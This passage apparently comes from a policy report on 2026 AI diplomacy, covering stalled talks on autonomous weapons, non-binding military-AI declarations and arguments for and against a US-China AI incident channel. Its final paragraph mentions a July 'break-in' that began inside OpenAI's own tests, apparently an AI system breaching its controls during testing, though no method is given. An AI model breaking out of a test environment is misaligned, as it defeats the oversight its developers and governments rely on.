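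The expert group's work came before the convention's review conference in November 2026. Two months earlier, Xinhua had quoted Russia as wanting national control and consensus for AI in general, and the United States now took a similar position on weapons. Le Poidevin reported during the 2026 talks that opposition from both countries had put any agreement in doubt. Supporters of a treaty can still negotiate in a forum where no country has a veto, as the landmine campaigners did, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not take part.

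Non-binding declarations have not fared much better. The United States endorsed the results of international summits on military AI in 2023 and 2024, but neither it nor China signed the declaration at the next one, in Spain in February 2026. If Trump and Xi did agree in Shenzhen that humans must take part in military decisions, they privately accepted something close to what most countries had requested for years, but in a form that gives those countries no right to check compliance.

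This record is discouraging for the pressure-first view. Smaller states have had a clear subject, a standing forum, large majorities and more than ten years. They put autonomous weapons on the agenda and kept them there, but they could not hold the United States to a position it had already taken. They never threatened to withhold anything, however, so the talks are evidence about diplomatic pressure, not the economic pressure that the middle-power proposal relies on.

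### Will the talks lead to limits?

Optimists about a US-China deal say the incident channel does not depend on trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides need only recognise they share some vulnerabilities. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help each government find out what had happened before it assumed an attack. The channel could become the first US-China mechanism designed specifically for an AI crisis. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks harder subjects such as military AI could follow once the two sides trust each other more.

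Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, sees the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the improvement outlast the two leaders' friendship, according to ABC News. Former American officials argue that the talks would give Washington useful information about China's progress and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That would give even officials who do not expect a treaty a reason to continue. Scher and colleagues had already sketched a route to a binding agreement in which secure channels are an early stage, and the events of September at least fit that route.

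Sceptics reply that the United States and China have opened direct lines before and failed to use them. When American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from Washington after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, accepts that an alert system is easily achievable but doubts that the two governments will use it well. He expects it to do little to reduce competition, because companies on both sides will keep looking for an advantage.

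The subjects the two governments avoided also support the sceptics' case. Bessent and He left chip controls out of their September talks, and nothing announced since would restrict training. The two governments gave different accounts of what their leaders agreed in Shenzhen. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, predicted in July that the first meeting might at best settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. The two governments have yet to agree on that definition, so they are a long way from enforcing a numerical limit.

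So far the two governments have only promised to talk and to send warnings, which fits the sceptics' account better. The optimists reasonably argue that such a promise can last without friendship, as long as both governments find it useful. Its usefulness may depend on the private companies that Harjani says are missing from the plan. The July break-in began inside OpenAI's own tests, so Washington could have sent a warning about it through a government channel only if the company had told Washington first.
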